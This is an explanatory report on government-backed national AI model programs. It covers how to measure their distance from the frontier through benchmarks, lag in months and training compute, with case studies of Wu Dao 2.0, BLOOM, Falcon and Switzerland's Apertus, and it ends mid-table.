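# The track record of national AI model programs

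## What a national AI model program is, and how to measure its distance from the frontier

A national AI model program is an effort, funded or organised by a government for stated national reasons, to build or adapt a general AI model at home. Such programs date from about 2021 and multiplied after the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By mid-2026, governments in 67 countries were backing AI projects of some kind, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Some of these governments want only a model that handles the national language properly. Others want to rival the frontier, meaning the most capable AI models anywhere at a given date.

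The more ambitious plans depend on the rarely stated claim that any government with enough money can reproduce what the best models do. Consensus Drift's *What I Heard in Delhi About Sovereign AI* reports that one camp at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026 thought AI sovereignty was sensible but feasible only for wealthier countries that can afford to build much of the technology themselves. On that view, feasibility depends almost entirely on wealth. The claim that money is enough has four versions, and evidence against one may not count against another.

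1. *Parity*: a government with enough money can match the frontier at the same date.
2. *Following*: it can reach the level that the frontier had some months earlier.
3. *Adaptation*: it can get a good enough national model by adapting a foreign one.
4. *Pooling*: it can match the frontier only by pooling resources with other states.

If this wording lets every failure be blamed on too little money, almost no evidence could count against the claim of parity, so the claim should cover only sums that governments have committed or could plausibly commit. The phrase "some months" makes the claim about following the frontier similarly loose. Models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less, according to *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. A government that follows a year behind has therefore paid for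 something that anyone can download, so the claim about following matters only if the delay is shorter than that.

The right budget depends on which version is true. If only the adaptation version is true, a few million dollars may buy most of what a government can get. If pooling is the only way to reach the frontier, money that states spend separately is largely wasted for that purpose. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) warns of duplicated and stranded public investment. A large national model that nobody uses because a better one is free would be an example.

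The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China on the theory that money cannot easily replace them. Until the summer of 2026, as Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) recounts, American policymakers took comfort in estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. Then the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which beat the best public American models in one test of front-end coding. The delay that export controls cause depends on how long a determined follower needs to catch up, so estimates of that delay depend on how one measures the gap.

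Who would have to sign an agreement to limit AI depends on whether other rich states can reach parity with the frontier. If they can, a treaty between the United States and China would leave all of them out. Otherwise, those two governments cover most of the frontier, though a treaty would still have to deal with followers. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, which would make a limit at that level hard to police.

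### How a model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer trains the model on trillions of tokens of text. At each token, the model assigns probabilities to what comes next, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The model learns grammar, facts and some reasoning because they help it predict the next token. In post-training, the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then rewards it for solving problems, until it follows instructions, reasons at length and uses tools.

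The project list in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* has an unusually full entry for A.X K1, a South Korean model from a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom, and it shows what these terms mean in practice. The model has 519 billion parameters, all of which must be kept in memory, but it computes with only 33 billion of them for any one token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, much of the model is divided into blocks, and a small routing component picks a few blocks for each token. Pretraining used about 10 trillion tokens and took about 73 days, on 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips at the start and 1,536 by the end. That is roughly 1.8 to 2.7 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour.

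Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents how the group fills gaps in its database of models, calculates power draw from the chips. It multiplies their number by the power rating of each, then by 1.82 for the rest of the server hardware and by about 1.08 for cooling and other losses. By this method, 1,536 chips rated at 700 watts each draw about 2.1 megawatts.

Data is a harder constraint for many countries. Epoch AI finds that training tokens per active parameter in open models have grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022, and A.X K1 was trained on about 300 tokens per active parameter. Few languages have trillions of tokens of written text, so a national model is trained mostly on English, code and synthetic text. The remaining input is people, which published budgets describe worst.

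The developer of a from-scratch model starts pretraining from random values, whereas adaptation starts from a model that has already been trained. When a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone may download them, run the model and continue training it. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) describes how Singapore did this for the second version of its SEA-LION models. The team took a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from the American company Meta, continued its pretraining on Southeast Asian text, and then trained it to follow instructions in those languages.

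Distillation is a subtler kind of borrowing, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The developer needs access only to the stronger model's answers. A model can therefore be trained from scratch in the strict sense, starting from random values, and still owe much of its skill to another model. Developers rarely document distillation, and its use is disputed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports an accusation by the US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. Distillation supports the claim that a program can follow the frontier more than the claim that it can match it, because there has to be a stronger model to learn from.

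### What counts, and four kinds of program

CNAS keeps an index of what it calls sovereign AI projects, which must have government backing, an explicit tie to national strategic interests, and material public investment in domestic computing, models or data. The definition sets no standard for quality or originality. A government can qualify by buying chips without training a model, or by giving Llama a few weeks of further training. Only about a third of the projects in the index involve a model. The index also leaves out the United States and China, the only country to have come close to the American frontier.

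A country can have AI sovereignty without building everything itself. Brookings treats sovereignty as a spectrum of ways to make independent decisions, well short of self-sufficiency. According to CNAS, most countries with model projects want to be able to run, modify and govern a model without depending on a foreign firm's service or licence. A program can therefore do what its minister promised and still be evidence that the country has not reached parity with the frontier.

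Programs differ in who does the work. In a state laboratory, the government employs the researchers, as Abu Dhabi does at the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models. In a public research consortium, universities and institutes share the work and usually train on a public supercomputer. One example is the Dutch GPT-NL project, which has about $15 million. Other governments subsidise private companies with chips, grants or investment and leave the engineering to them, as South Korea did with A.X K1. Chavez notes a looser form of this approach in France and Germany, which supported the 2023 funding rounds of their start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha.

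A fourth kind of program adapts a foreign model. It overlaps with the others because it is defined by method. Taiwan's TAIDE, which began in 2023 with a budget of $7.4 million, trained Meta's Llama further on Taiwanese government and media text. Singapore's SEA-LION is harder to classify because its first version was trained from scratch, its second was built on Llama, and its third on Google's Gemma 2. It seems best to count a model as an adaptation whenever it started from someone else's weights, regardless of who employed the engineers, because those weights largely determine its cost and capability.

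The only official threshold for how much further training would make a foreign model one's own comes from European law. Under the European Commission's guidelines, as explained in its *General FAQ*, a developer who modifies a general AI model takes on the legal duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. By that test, hardly any adapted national model would count as domestic.

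### Scores on a common test

The obvious way to compare two models is to give them the same test. Several groups combine many tests into one number, such as Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index and Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores are comparable only within one version of an index, because the publisher replaces easy tests with harder ones as models improve. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) avoids this problem by applying version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index to every model at every date, but models from 2023 score so low on the 2026 tests that their order is noisy.

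Tests also become less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. Even on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions chosen to be hard for AI, the best models' scores rose by 30 percentage points within a year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). When the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the model scored 97% on a mathematics competition where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

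The choice of tests can change the result a lot. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 was about level with American models that were two months old. On CAISI's own suite, which is partly non-public, V4 was about eight months behind. CAISI is part of a government that has an interest in the answer, but it committed to the suite before seeing results. An independent comparison of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, also found a larger gap on private tests, with open models 8 to 10 months behind on those and 4 to 6 on public ones. Developers can train towards public tests, on purpose or by accident.

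Votes make the gap look even smaller. On the Arena leaderboard, where people compare two anonymous answers and pick the better one, Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points in March 2026 and Alibaba's had 1,449. That 54-point gap means voters prefer Anthropic's model about 58 times in 100. On a similar scale that CAISI uses for solving tasks, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, which means its odds of solving a given problem were more than ten times as high. Both results can be right, because most people's questions are not hard enough to separate the models.

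### Lag in months

A lag is the time between a frontier model first reaching a score and another model matching it on the same test. CAISI got its eight-month figure this way, since DeepSeek V4 performed about as well in April 2026 as OpenAI's GPT-5 had in August 2025. Months are easier to grasp than index points, and they suit the following version of the claim exactly.

The measured lag depends on what counts as matching the frontier. For each day from January to May 2026, Epoch AI compared the best open model with past frontier models. When it counted the open model as matching an older one if it scored higher in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the test data, the average lag was four months. When it required a strictly higher estimate, the lag was six months. For China, it treated scores within one point as equal and found an average lag of seven months since 2023, with a range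 of four to fourteen.

A model is closest to the frontier on the day it is released, and the distance then grows until its maker releases another. The lag reported in a press release is therefore the smallest the program will have for some time. Daily averages like Epoch's correct for this. If a program releases one model and stops, its lag grows by a month every month.

A model can be only a few months behind the frontier and still score well below the best model. In June 2026 the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, which yaroslavvb counts as 3.4 months behind because GPT-5.4 had reached that level in March. By then the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. Leading companies do not always release their strongest models, so every lag measured against the public frontier is probably an underestimate. Lags also differ by field. In October 2026 Epoch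 estimated that open models were 6 to 7 months behind in cybersecurity, compared with the four months it had found overall in May.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. For a language model one can estimate it from two published figures:

C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about twice as many, which adds 4.

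Suppose a national model has 200 billion parameters, of which 20 billion are active for any token, and is trained on 5 trillion tokens. Then C ≈ 6 × (20 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP. Using all 200 billion parameters would make the figure ten times too high, a mistake to watch for when a ministry announces the size of its model. For A.X K1, a real model, C is about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

Training compute can also be estimated by multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chip's peak speed, and the share of that peak that training achieves, which Epoch AI puts at 30 to 50% for large runs. For A.X K1, which used low-precision arithmetic, this gives two to five times the figure from counting operations. Epoch prefers to count operations when enough details are available. Even then, it gives its figures wide margins of error, a factor of 3 either way for those it labels confident,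 10 for likely and 31 for speculative.

European Union law uses training compute to classify AI models. The European Commission treats more than 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and the AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has capabilities matching those of the most advanced models. The 10^25 threshold is now outdated. Epoch's speculative estimate for Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would still be above the threshold if it were 31 times too high.

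Compute is a valuable measure of distance because developers can't train a model to do well on it, as they can with a benchmark, but it measures what went into a model rather than what the model can do. DeepSeek-R1 and xAI's Grok 3 came out within a month of each other in early 2025 and score within a point of each other on Epoch's index, though R1 used roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP and Grok 3 roughly 3.5 × 10^26. This is partly because DeepSeek had post-trained R1 to reason at length before answering. The compute formula does not capture the effect of that post-training, or of distillation or better data. A program with a hundredth of the frontier's compute is probably behind, but we can't tell how far from compute alone.

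### Tests in the national language

Many programs report their best results on tests in the national language. These tests show whether a model serves people in their own language and knows their country, rather than how capable it is in general. In 2023, a model from Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, gave the date of National Day as 1 October, which is China's holiday, instead of 10 October, which is Taiwan's. A mathematics test would not have revealed this error. Chavez suggests that training data from China made such errors more likely.

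The two kinds of result can conflict for the same model. The first SEA-LION models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, did better than OpenAI's GPT-4 at judging the emotional tone of text in Southeast Asian languages, but GPT-4 was far better overall. This is some evidence that the SEA-LION models were useful, but no evidence that they matched GPT-4 in general ability.

Beating a foreign model suggests that a national model is near the frontier only if the foreign model is near it too. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a model that Switzerland trained from scratch, to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama 4 Scout. This is a real gain for an office that may not send its papers abroad. But Llama 4 Scout was far from the frontier when Meta released it in April 2025. It scores about 130 on Epoch's index, compared with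 about 147 for OpenAI's o3, which came out the same month.

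## The first large models built with public money, 2021–2023

GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Its training compute was about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, estimated with the formula C ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Within three years, a Beijing academy, an international collective using a French supercomputer, and a state institute in Abu Dhabi had each used public money to train a model with at least as many parameters. Their sponsors often quoted parameter counts, which were a poor guide to the models' capabilities.

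### Wu Dao 2.0, Beijing, 2021

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2018, unveiled Wu Dao 2.0 at its annual conference on 1 June 2021. *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021) reports that the Ministry of Science and Technology and Beijing's city government had both helped fund the academy, but does not give the amount. Jie Tang, a professor at Tsinghua University, led the work. The team of more than 100 came from Tsinghua, two other universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, according to Tsinghua University's *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*.

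Wu Dao was a family of four projects. Wen Hui generated text and images, Wen Lan matched pictures to text after training on 650 million image-text pairs, Wen Yuan handled Chinese, and Wen Su predicted the structure of proteins. Most coverage led with the size of one Wen Hui model, which had 1.75 trillion parameters. That was ten times as many as GPT-3 had and, as Global Times' *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (2021) noted, more than the 1.6 trillion of Google's Switch Transformer.

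It was also a mixture of experts, so it used only some of its parameters to process each token. The formula needs the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens, and the academy's launch figures included neither. If the academy used as many tokens as OpenAI had for GPT-3, training with all 1.75 trillion parameters active would have taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, ten times as much as GPT-3. With 1% of them active, it would have taken a tenth as much as GPT-3.

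The academy did do some difficult engineering to reach that parameter count. Google's mixture-of-experts system needed Google's own chips and software. Tang's team wrote a replacement called FastMoE that ran on ordinary GPUs and on Chinese supercomputers, and released the code. Tsinghua University says it is 47 times as fast as a naive version in PyTorch, a standard programming framework. The second Wu Dao followed the first in less than three months, which Du attributes mainly to access to the national supercomputers, on which some core members had already worked.

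There is much less evidence about ability, and nearly all of it came from the academy. The academy announced that Wu Dao's sub-models had beaten OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching English text with images, and that its image generator CogView had beaten OpenAI's DALL-E. It also reported near-human poetry in blind tests. These results came from separate sub-models, so they don't show how good the largest model was.

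*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), the broadest outside evaluation of the period, ran 30 models from 12 organisations through the same tests. It did not include Wu Dao 2.0, but it tested GLM-130B, which Tsinghua released in 2022 using a training method from Wen Hui. GLM-130B had about a thirteenth of Wu Dao 2.0's parameters and placed among the ten most accurate models.

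The academy did not keep building at that scale. The language models in Wu Dao 3.0, which it released in June 2023, had 7 and 33 billion parameters. The people around Wu Dao had a longer influence. Tang's team had founded Zhipu, the company that later made GLM-5.2.

### BLOOM, France, 2022

BLOOM began with a grant of computing time from GENCI, the French national supercomputing agency, on Jean Zay, a state-funded machine near Paris. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, and French researchers working on language then started a collaboration called BigScience to use the time. BigScience valued the grant at about €3 million, excluding labour, much of which was voluntary. The paper *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than 1,200 people from 38 countries registered and that hundreds of them contributed directly, in 30 working groups.

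BLOOM was only loosely a national program, because more of its participants came from the United States than from any other country and its stated aim was to open up research on large models. It is better evidence of what a public supercomputer can do than of what a government can do when it wants its own model.

The participants chose the training text largely by hand. They began with eight of the world's most spoken languages, and any three or more people fluent in another language could add it if they agreed to select its sources. The final 1.61 terabytes of text covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and 30% of it was English. All the Niger-Congo languages together, including Swahili and Yoruba, made up about 0.4 gigabytes, and the model learned little from this small share. BLOOM scored 45.6 translating from French into English and 1.3 from Swahili into Yoruba on BLEU,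 which measures how closely a translation overlaps with a human one on a scale from 0 to 100.

Training took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 chips and used 1,082,990 GPU-hours. The model had 176 billion parameters, all active, and saw 366 billion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (176 × 10^9) × (366 × 10^9) ≈ 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP. Dividing that by the GPU-hours gives about 99 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 32% of the A100's peak, which is within the range Epoch AI considers normal for large runs. One or two chips failed each week, and spare machines took over automatically. Le Scao and colleagues estimate that the final run caused only 37% of the project's carbon emissions, with trial runs and testing causing the rest. A government that budgets only for the final run will therefore probably budget too little.

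While BLOOM was training, Google's DeepMind published a study, usually named after its model Chinchilla, of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between parameters and tokens. It recommended roughly 20 tokens per parameter, while BLOOM had about two. Under this rule, a model with N parameters needs training compute C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N². Setting C to BLOOM's 3.9 × 10^23 gives N ≈ 57 billion, with about 1.1 trillion tokens. BLOOM was therefore about three times too large for its compute. BigScience's corpus had only 341 billion tokens, and in response to the study it trained BLOOM on another 25 billion repeated tokens.

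The HELM results fit this account. Liang and colleagues compared models in pairs on 16 kinds of task, all in English. OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which had extra training to follow instructions, won more than 90% of its comparisons on accuracy. BLOOM placed at the bottom of the top ten among the 30 models, next to another very large model, J1-Jumbo from the Israeli company AI21. Two models with about 52 billion parameters each, from Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere, were in the top half. Across model families, the number of parameters predicted accuracy poorly.

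Le Scao and colleagues interpreted the same results as showing that BLOOM was roughly level with the original GPT-3, released about two years earlier, and behind newer English models, including Meta's OPT, which was also open. That may be slightly generous, because HELM left out Google's PaLM, probably the strongest language model of 2022, and BLOOM did badly on tests of knowledge. It scored 31% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing gets 25%, according to the scores collected in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). GPT-3 had scored about 44% in 2020, and PaLM scored 69%, though the testing set-ups were not identical.

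OPT-66B, a smaller version of OPT with 66 billion parameters, used less than a fifth of BLOOM's compute but scored almost the same on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense (76.3% to BLOOM's 76.4%). BLOOM led on several other tests in the same collection, including MMLU, where OPT-66B scored 27%, barely above chance.

I would not judge BLOOM too harshly, partly because the outside tests were in English and 70% of its training text was not. In the developers' own tests, it summarised text in several languages better than the largest OPT model did, and after seeing one example it often translated as well as M2M-100, a dedicated translation model. The rankings were also unreliable. On one question-answering test, Liang and colleagues cut BLOOM's accuracy from around 60% to 8.5% just by changing the format of the prompt. I would trust the broad finding that BLOOM was somewhere near GPT-3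 more than its exact rank.

BigScience later trained BLOOM further on a large set of tasks written as instructions. The resulting model, BLOOMZ, scored much higher on tests where BLOOM had been close to chance. BigScience never trained a larger successor, but some of its people worked on a larger model elsewhere. Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay, who had worked on BLOOM's design, co-wrote the paper on Abu Dhabi's Falcon models.

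### Falcon, Abu Dhabi, 2023

The Technology Innovation Institute, part of the Abu Dhabi government's Advanced Technology Research Council, took a different approach from BigScience, drawing most of its text from the web and cleaning it automatically. Its researchers began writing their training software in August 2022 and started training that December. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) reports small-scale experiments suggesting that hand-picked sources added little to well-filtered web text and sometimes made a model worse. The final corpus contained 5 trillion tokens of English, about 15 times the size of BLOOM's corpus.

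They trained three models, with 7, 40 and 180 billion parameters.

| Model | Tokens | A100 chips | Compute, FLOP | Average score on the developers' tests | Closest rival, by their account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 1.5 trillion | 384 | 6 × 10^22 | 60.8 | below GPT-3 |
| Falcon-40B | 1 trillion | 384 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 67.1 | Chinchilla |
| Falcon-180B | 3.5 trillion | 4,096 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 70.3 | Google's PaLM 2 Large |

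Almazrouei and colleagues give compute in petaflop-days, and their figures agree with the formula to within 1%.

Falcon-40B is close to the model that BigScience should have built instead of BLOOM. It had a quarter of BLOOM's parameters and was trained on nearly three times as many tokens, using the same number of chips and about 60% of the compute. Its developers reported that it performed about as well as Chinchilla, which was well ahead of GPT-3.

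Falcon-180B was a much bigger project. Almazrouei and colleagues did not publish its cost, but if the chips ran at 30 to 50% of their peak, training took between 7 and 11 million GPU-hours, or 10 to 16 weeks on 4,096 chips. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that would have cost $13 million to $22 million. The institute trained the model, Abu Dhabi's best-known national model, on chips rented from Amazon's cloud and almost entirely on English text.

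Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement announced that the 40B and 180B models had both quickly reached the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models. Almazrouei and colleagues ranked Falcon-180B in the world's top three, in the company of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 Large.

Falcon's developers compared Falcon-180B with GPT-4 on only a limited set of tasks, and on their broader tests they described it as nearing PaLM 2 Large. Their report covered only pretraining and left most of the work of turning Falcon into a useful assistant for later. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024), a survey of the field, nonetheless repeated that Falcon-180B's results were comparable to GPT-4's. The survey also noted that running the model took at least 320 gigabytes of memory, compared with 40 for Falcon-40B.

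Falcon models led the leaderboard twice, each time for about two months. Falcon-40B reached the top in late May 2023, and in July Meta released Llama 2, whose largest version, with 70 billion parameters, scored higher. Falcon-180B retook the lead in September with 68.7 points to Llama 2's 67.4, using 4.5 times as much training compute. In early November the Chinese start-up 01.AI released Yi-34B, which overtook Falcon-180B with 34 billion parameters and about a sixth of the compute.

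That leaderboard's tests were public, so a lead on it meant less than it sounds. But this was equally true for Yi and Llama, and the memory needed to run Falcon-180B was a disadvantage regardless of the scores. A developer choosing an open model at the end of 2023 had little reason to pick Falcon-180B.

### Were they really of frontier size?

The numbers are better evidence that size didn't bring frontier ability than that public bodies could build models of frontier size.

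| Model | Parameters | Training compute, FLOP | Frontier model of the time | Its training compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu Dao 2.0, June 2021 | 1.75 trillion, active share not published | not calculable | GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 |
| BLOOM, July 2022 | 176 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | PaLM | 2.5 × 10^24 |
| Falcon-180B, September 2023 | 180 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 | GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 |

Only Wu Dao 2.0 had more parameters than the frontier models of its time, but it was a mixture of experts, the kind of model for which parameter count is least informative. BLOOM matched GPT-3 in size, but by the time it came out, PaLM had 540 billion parameters and had used more than six times BLOOM's compute. OpenAI has not published the size of GPT-4, so the last figure in the table is an estimate from Epoch AI. If it is right, Falcon-180B used a little less than a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Both BLOOM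 and Falcon-180B would have been frontier-sized one or two years earlier.

Almazrouei and colleagues estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about 18 months in pretraining compute, and that the gap was not growing. Their own model, Falcon-180B, fits this estimate well. It came out 17 months after PaLM and used 50% more compute.

Scale still helped. Falcon-180B used 15 times as much compute as Falcon-40B and scored 3.2 points higher, and its developers thought it was close to one of Google's best models. But parameter count alone was a poor guide to a model's quality. BLOOM was trained on too few tokens for its size, and at release both BLOOM and Falcon had had little of the post-training that was improving OpenAI's models. Liang and colleagues found that the two models in HELM with the most post-training, text-davinci-002 and Anthropic's, were among the three most accurate, although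 Anthropic's had a tenth as many parameters as the model it was competing with for second place.

Falcon is the most informative test of the claim that money is enough. It is the best early evidence that money can be enough to follow the leaders, because a small state with no big AI company of its own built a model only months behind PaLM 2 Large, if its developers' tests are reliable. It is much weaker evidence about parity. A government as rich as Abu Dhabi's could have paid for a training run several times larger, so a $20 million attempt that fell short of GPT-4 doesn't show what a $200 million attempt would have done. Falcon does show how quickly such a purchase lost its value, since anyone could download a better model for free two months after its release.

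### From 180 billion parameters back to 7 billion

The institute did not make that larger attempt. Falcon 2, released in May 2024, had 11 billion parameters, and the Falcon-H1 family of 2025 ranged from 500 million to 34 billion. In Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi's TII Launches Arabic Version of Its Falcon LLM*, Hakim Hacid, the institute's chief AI researcher, said the aim was to build capable models for small devices, where privacy and low energy use matter. The Technology Innovation Institute's *Big leap for UAE's homegrown AI* reports that the institute deliberately put efficiency ahead of scale in a later 7-billion-parameter reasoning model.

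That may well be the full explanation, but the institute also had a strong reason to avoid competing on scale. If Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4 is about right, frontier models had reached roughly 130 times the compute of Falcon-180B by July 2025. To keep its 2023 position, a program would have had to multiply its spending many times over, and keep doing so.

It was easier to compete in Arabic. Popular AI tools often gave Arabic answers that were grammatical but missed the meaning, or failed on dialect, according to Technology Innovation Institute's *UAE-built Arabic AI model outperforms systems twice its size*. In January 2026 the institute released Arabic versions of Falcon-H1 with 3, 7 and 34 billion parameters. The models trained on about 300 billion tokens, split almost equally among Arabic, English and a multilingual mix, according to the institute's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*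 (2026). For the largest model, this works out to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixtieth of the compute used to train Falcon-180B, excluding the compute already used to train the Falcon-H1 models.

The 34-billion-parameter version scored about 75% on the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard, ahead of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The 7-billion version beat similar-sized models from Qatar and Saudi Arabia. These are good results for the money, but Llama 3.3 was more than a year old by then and had never been a frontier model.

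In October 2026 the institute narrowed its target again, this time to a single dialect, with Falcon-Emirati, a 7-billion-parameter model built on the Arabic version of Falcon-H1. Al Bayan's *معهد الابتكار التكنولوجي يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026) reports that researchers trained it further on Emirati material, standard Arabic texts about Emirati culture and heritage, and synthetic text made from linguistic resources for the dialect. It scored 84.83% on Alyah, a test of everyday Emirati speech, figurative expressions, heritage and poetry, which was higher than every other open model in the comparison. The comparison did not include the closed models that most people use.

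Faisal Al Bannai, the research council's secretary general, said at the launch that having these abilities inside the country gave it real freedom to keep developing them and set its own priorities. In 2023 the same institute had advertised a place among the world's top three. Abu Dhabi still develops large general models, but they now come from its AI university. *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (Combs, 2026) covered the university's K2 Horizon series in September 2026.

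## European models trained on public supercomputers, 2023–2026

BLOOM had shown that researchers without a big company behind them could train a large model on a supercomputer the state already owned. Most European programs since then have worked the same way. A team wins a research grant, which mostly pays salaries, and applies separately for computing time, usually to the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and its member states buy and share supercomputers. Successful applicants receive a number of chip-hours to use by a set date. Universities and institutes then divide the work. They leave out text whose owners object to AI training, because EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to respect such objections. The law also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

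Computing time on a public supercomputer can be worth more than a project's grant. EuroHPC gave the German project OpenGPT-X and the research centre AI Sweden 2.2 million node-hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, for use between May 2024 and April 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroLingua GPT*. Each node holds four Nvidia H100 chips, and the German science news service idw reported the award as 8.8 million GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $18 million, more than the whole budget of the Dutch GPT-NL project. Published budgets usually leave out this computing time, so they understate what the models cost.

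### Apertus, Switzerland, 2025

Switzerland's arrangement was simpler than most because the supercomputer's operator was a partner and could decide for itself how much computing time to provide. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), which runs the Alps supercomputer. CSCS provided more than 10 million GPU-hours for Apertus and related research models, according to EPFL's *Apertus*, and the universities' governing board and the telecoms company Swisscom contributed funding. In July 2025 the partners announced a late-summer release, and they released Apertus on schedule on 2 September.

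The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, all active. The team trained it on 15 trillion tokens, using between 2,048 and 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips in Alps. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, put its training compute at 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP, nearly twice that of Falcon-180B, and the main run at about 6 million GPU-hours. Those figures imply that each chip reached about a third of its peak speed, much as in the BLOOM run. At $2 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about $12 million.

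The 6 million hours exclude failures, restarts and slow early weeks. With those included, the team estimated that a realistic run takes 90 days on 4,096 chips, or 8.8 million GPU-hours. A public centre should therefore plan to lose almost one hour of chip time for every two useful hours.

Much of the lost time came from sharing a machine built for many kinds of science. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) report in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that training speed varied widely at first, partly because other users' jobs slowed the shared file system. The engineers moved the 63 terabytes of training data to faster storage. A bug in the Linux kernel also kept crashing nodes. Linux developers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest kernel that CSCS had validated for Alps still contained it.

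Work on Apertus also disrupted other users of the supercomputer. Converting the text into tokens took only about 60 node-hours, but it strained the storage so much that other groups temporarily lost access to part of it. When researchers checked which websites allowed crawling, they sent so many requests that internet providers suspected an attack. If the providers had blocked the supercomputing centre's addresses, every scientist using the centre would have lost access to outside services.

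The schedule also limited the model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues suspect that their peak learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the parameters, was too low, but they had no time to test other values at full scale. They left out a mixture-of-experts design because they had not tested it enough. They also tried a less precise number format, which raised speed by about 26%, but went back to the old format when the model's errors jumped after about 300 billion tokens.

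#### Data rules

The team took its text from public web archives covering 2013 to 2024. It then checked the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that had supplied the most text. For each site, it read the January 2025 version of robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may copy. If the file barred AI crawlers, the team deleted the site's text from all years. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the rest. Sites without a readable file stayed in.

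Next, the researchers replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and in nine languages they dropped the 5% of documents a classifier rated most toxic. To stop the model from reproducing its training text, they left about 2% of tokens out of the calculation used to update its parameters. The model therefore never learned to predict certain words in a passage, so its output diverged from the original. The method worked even for passages the model had seen 128 times.

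About 40% of the training data was not in English, and it covered 1,811 languages. The language count reflects the contents of the web archive more than the model's abilities. The researchers kept each language in roughly its natural proportion, so most contributed very little text, and later instruction training covered 149 languages.

#### Scores

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran the same tests on Apertus and competing models, including other public European models such as Salamandra, from Spain's ALIA program, and Teuken, from OpenGPT-X. The table gives percentages for the versions trained to follow instructions.

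| Model | Developer | Released | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-70B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 69.6 | 77.6 | 75.2 |
| Apertus-8B | Switzerland | September 2025 | 60.9 | 62.9 | 71.7 |
| EuroLLM-22B, preview | European consortium | 2025 | 65.3 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
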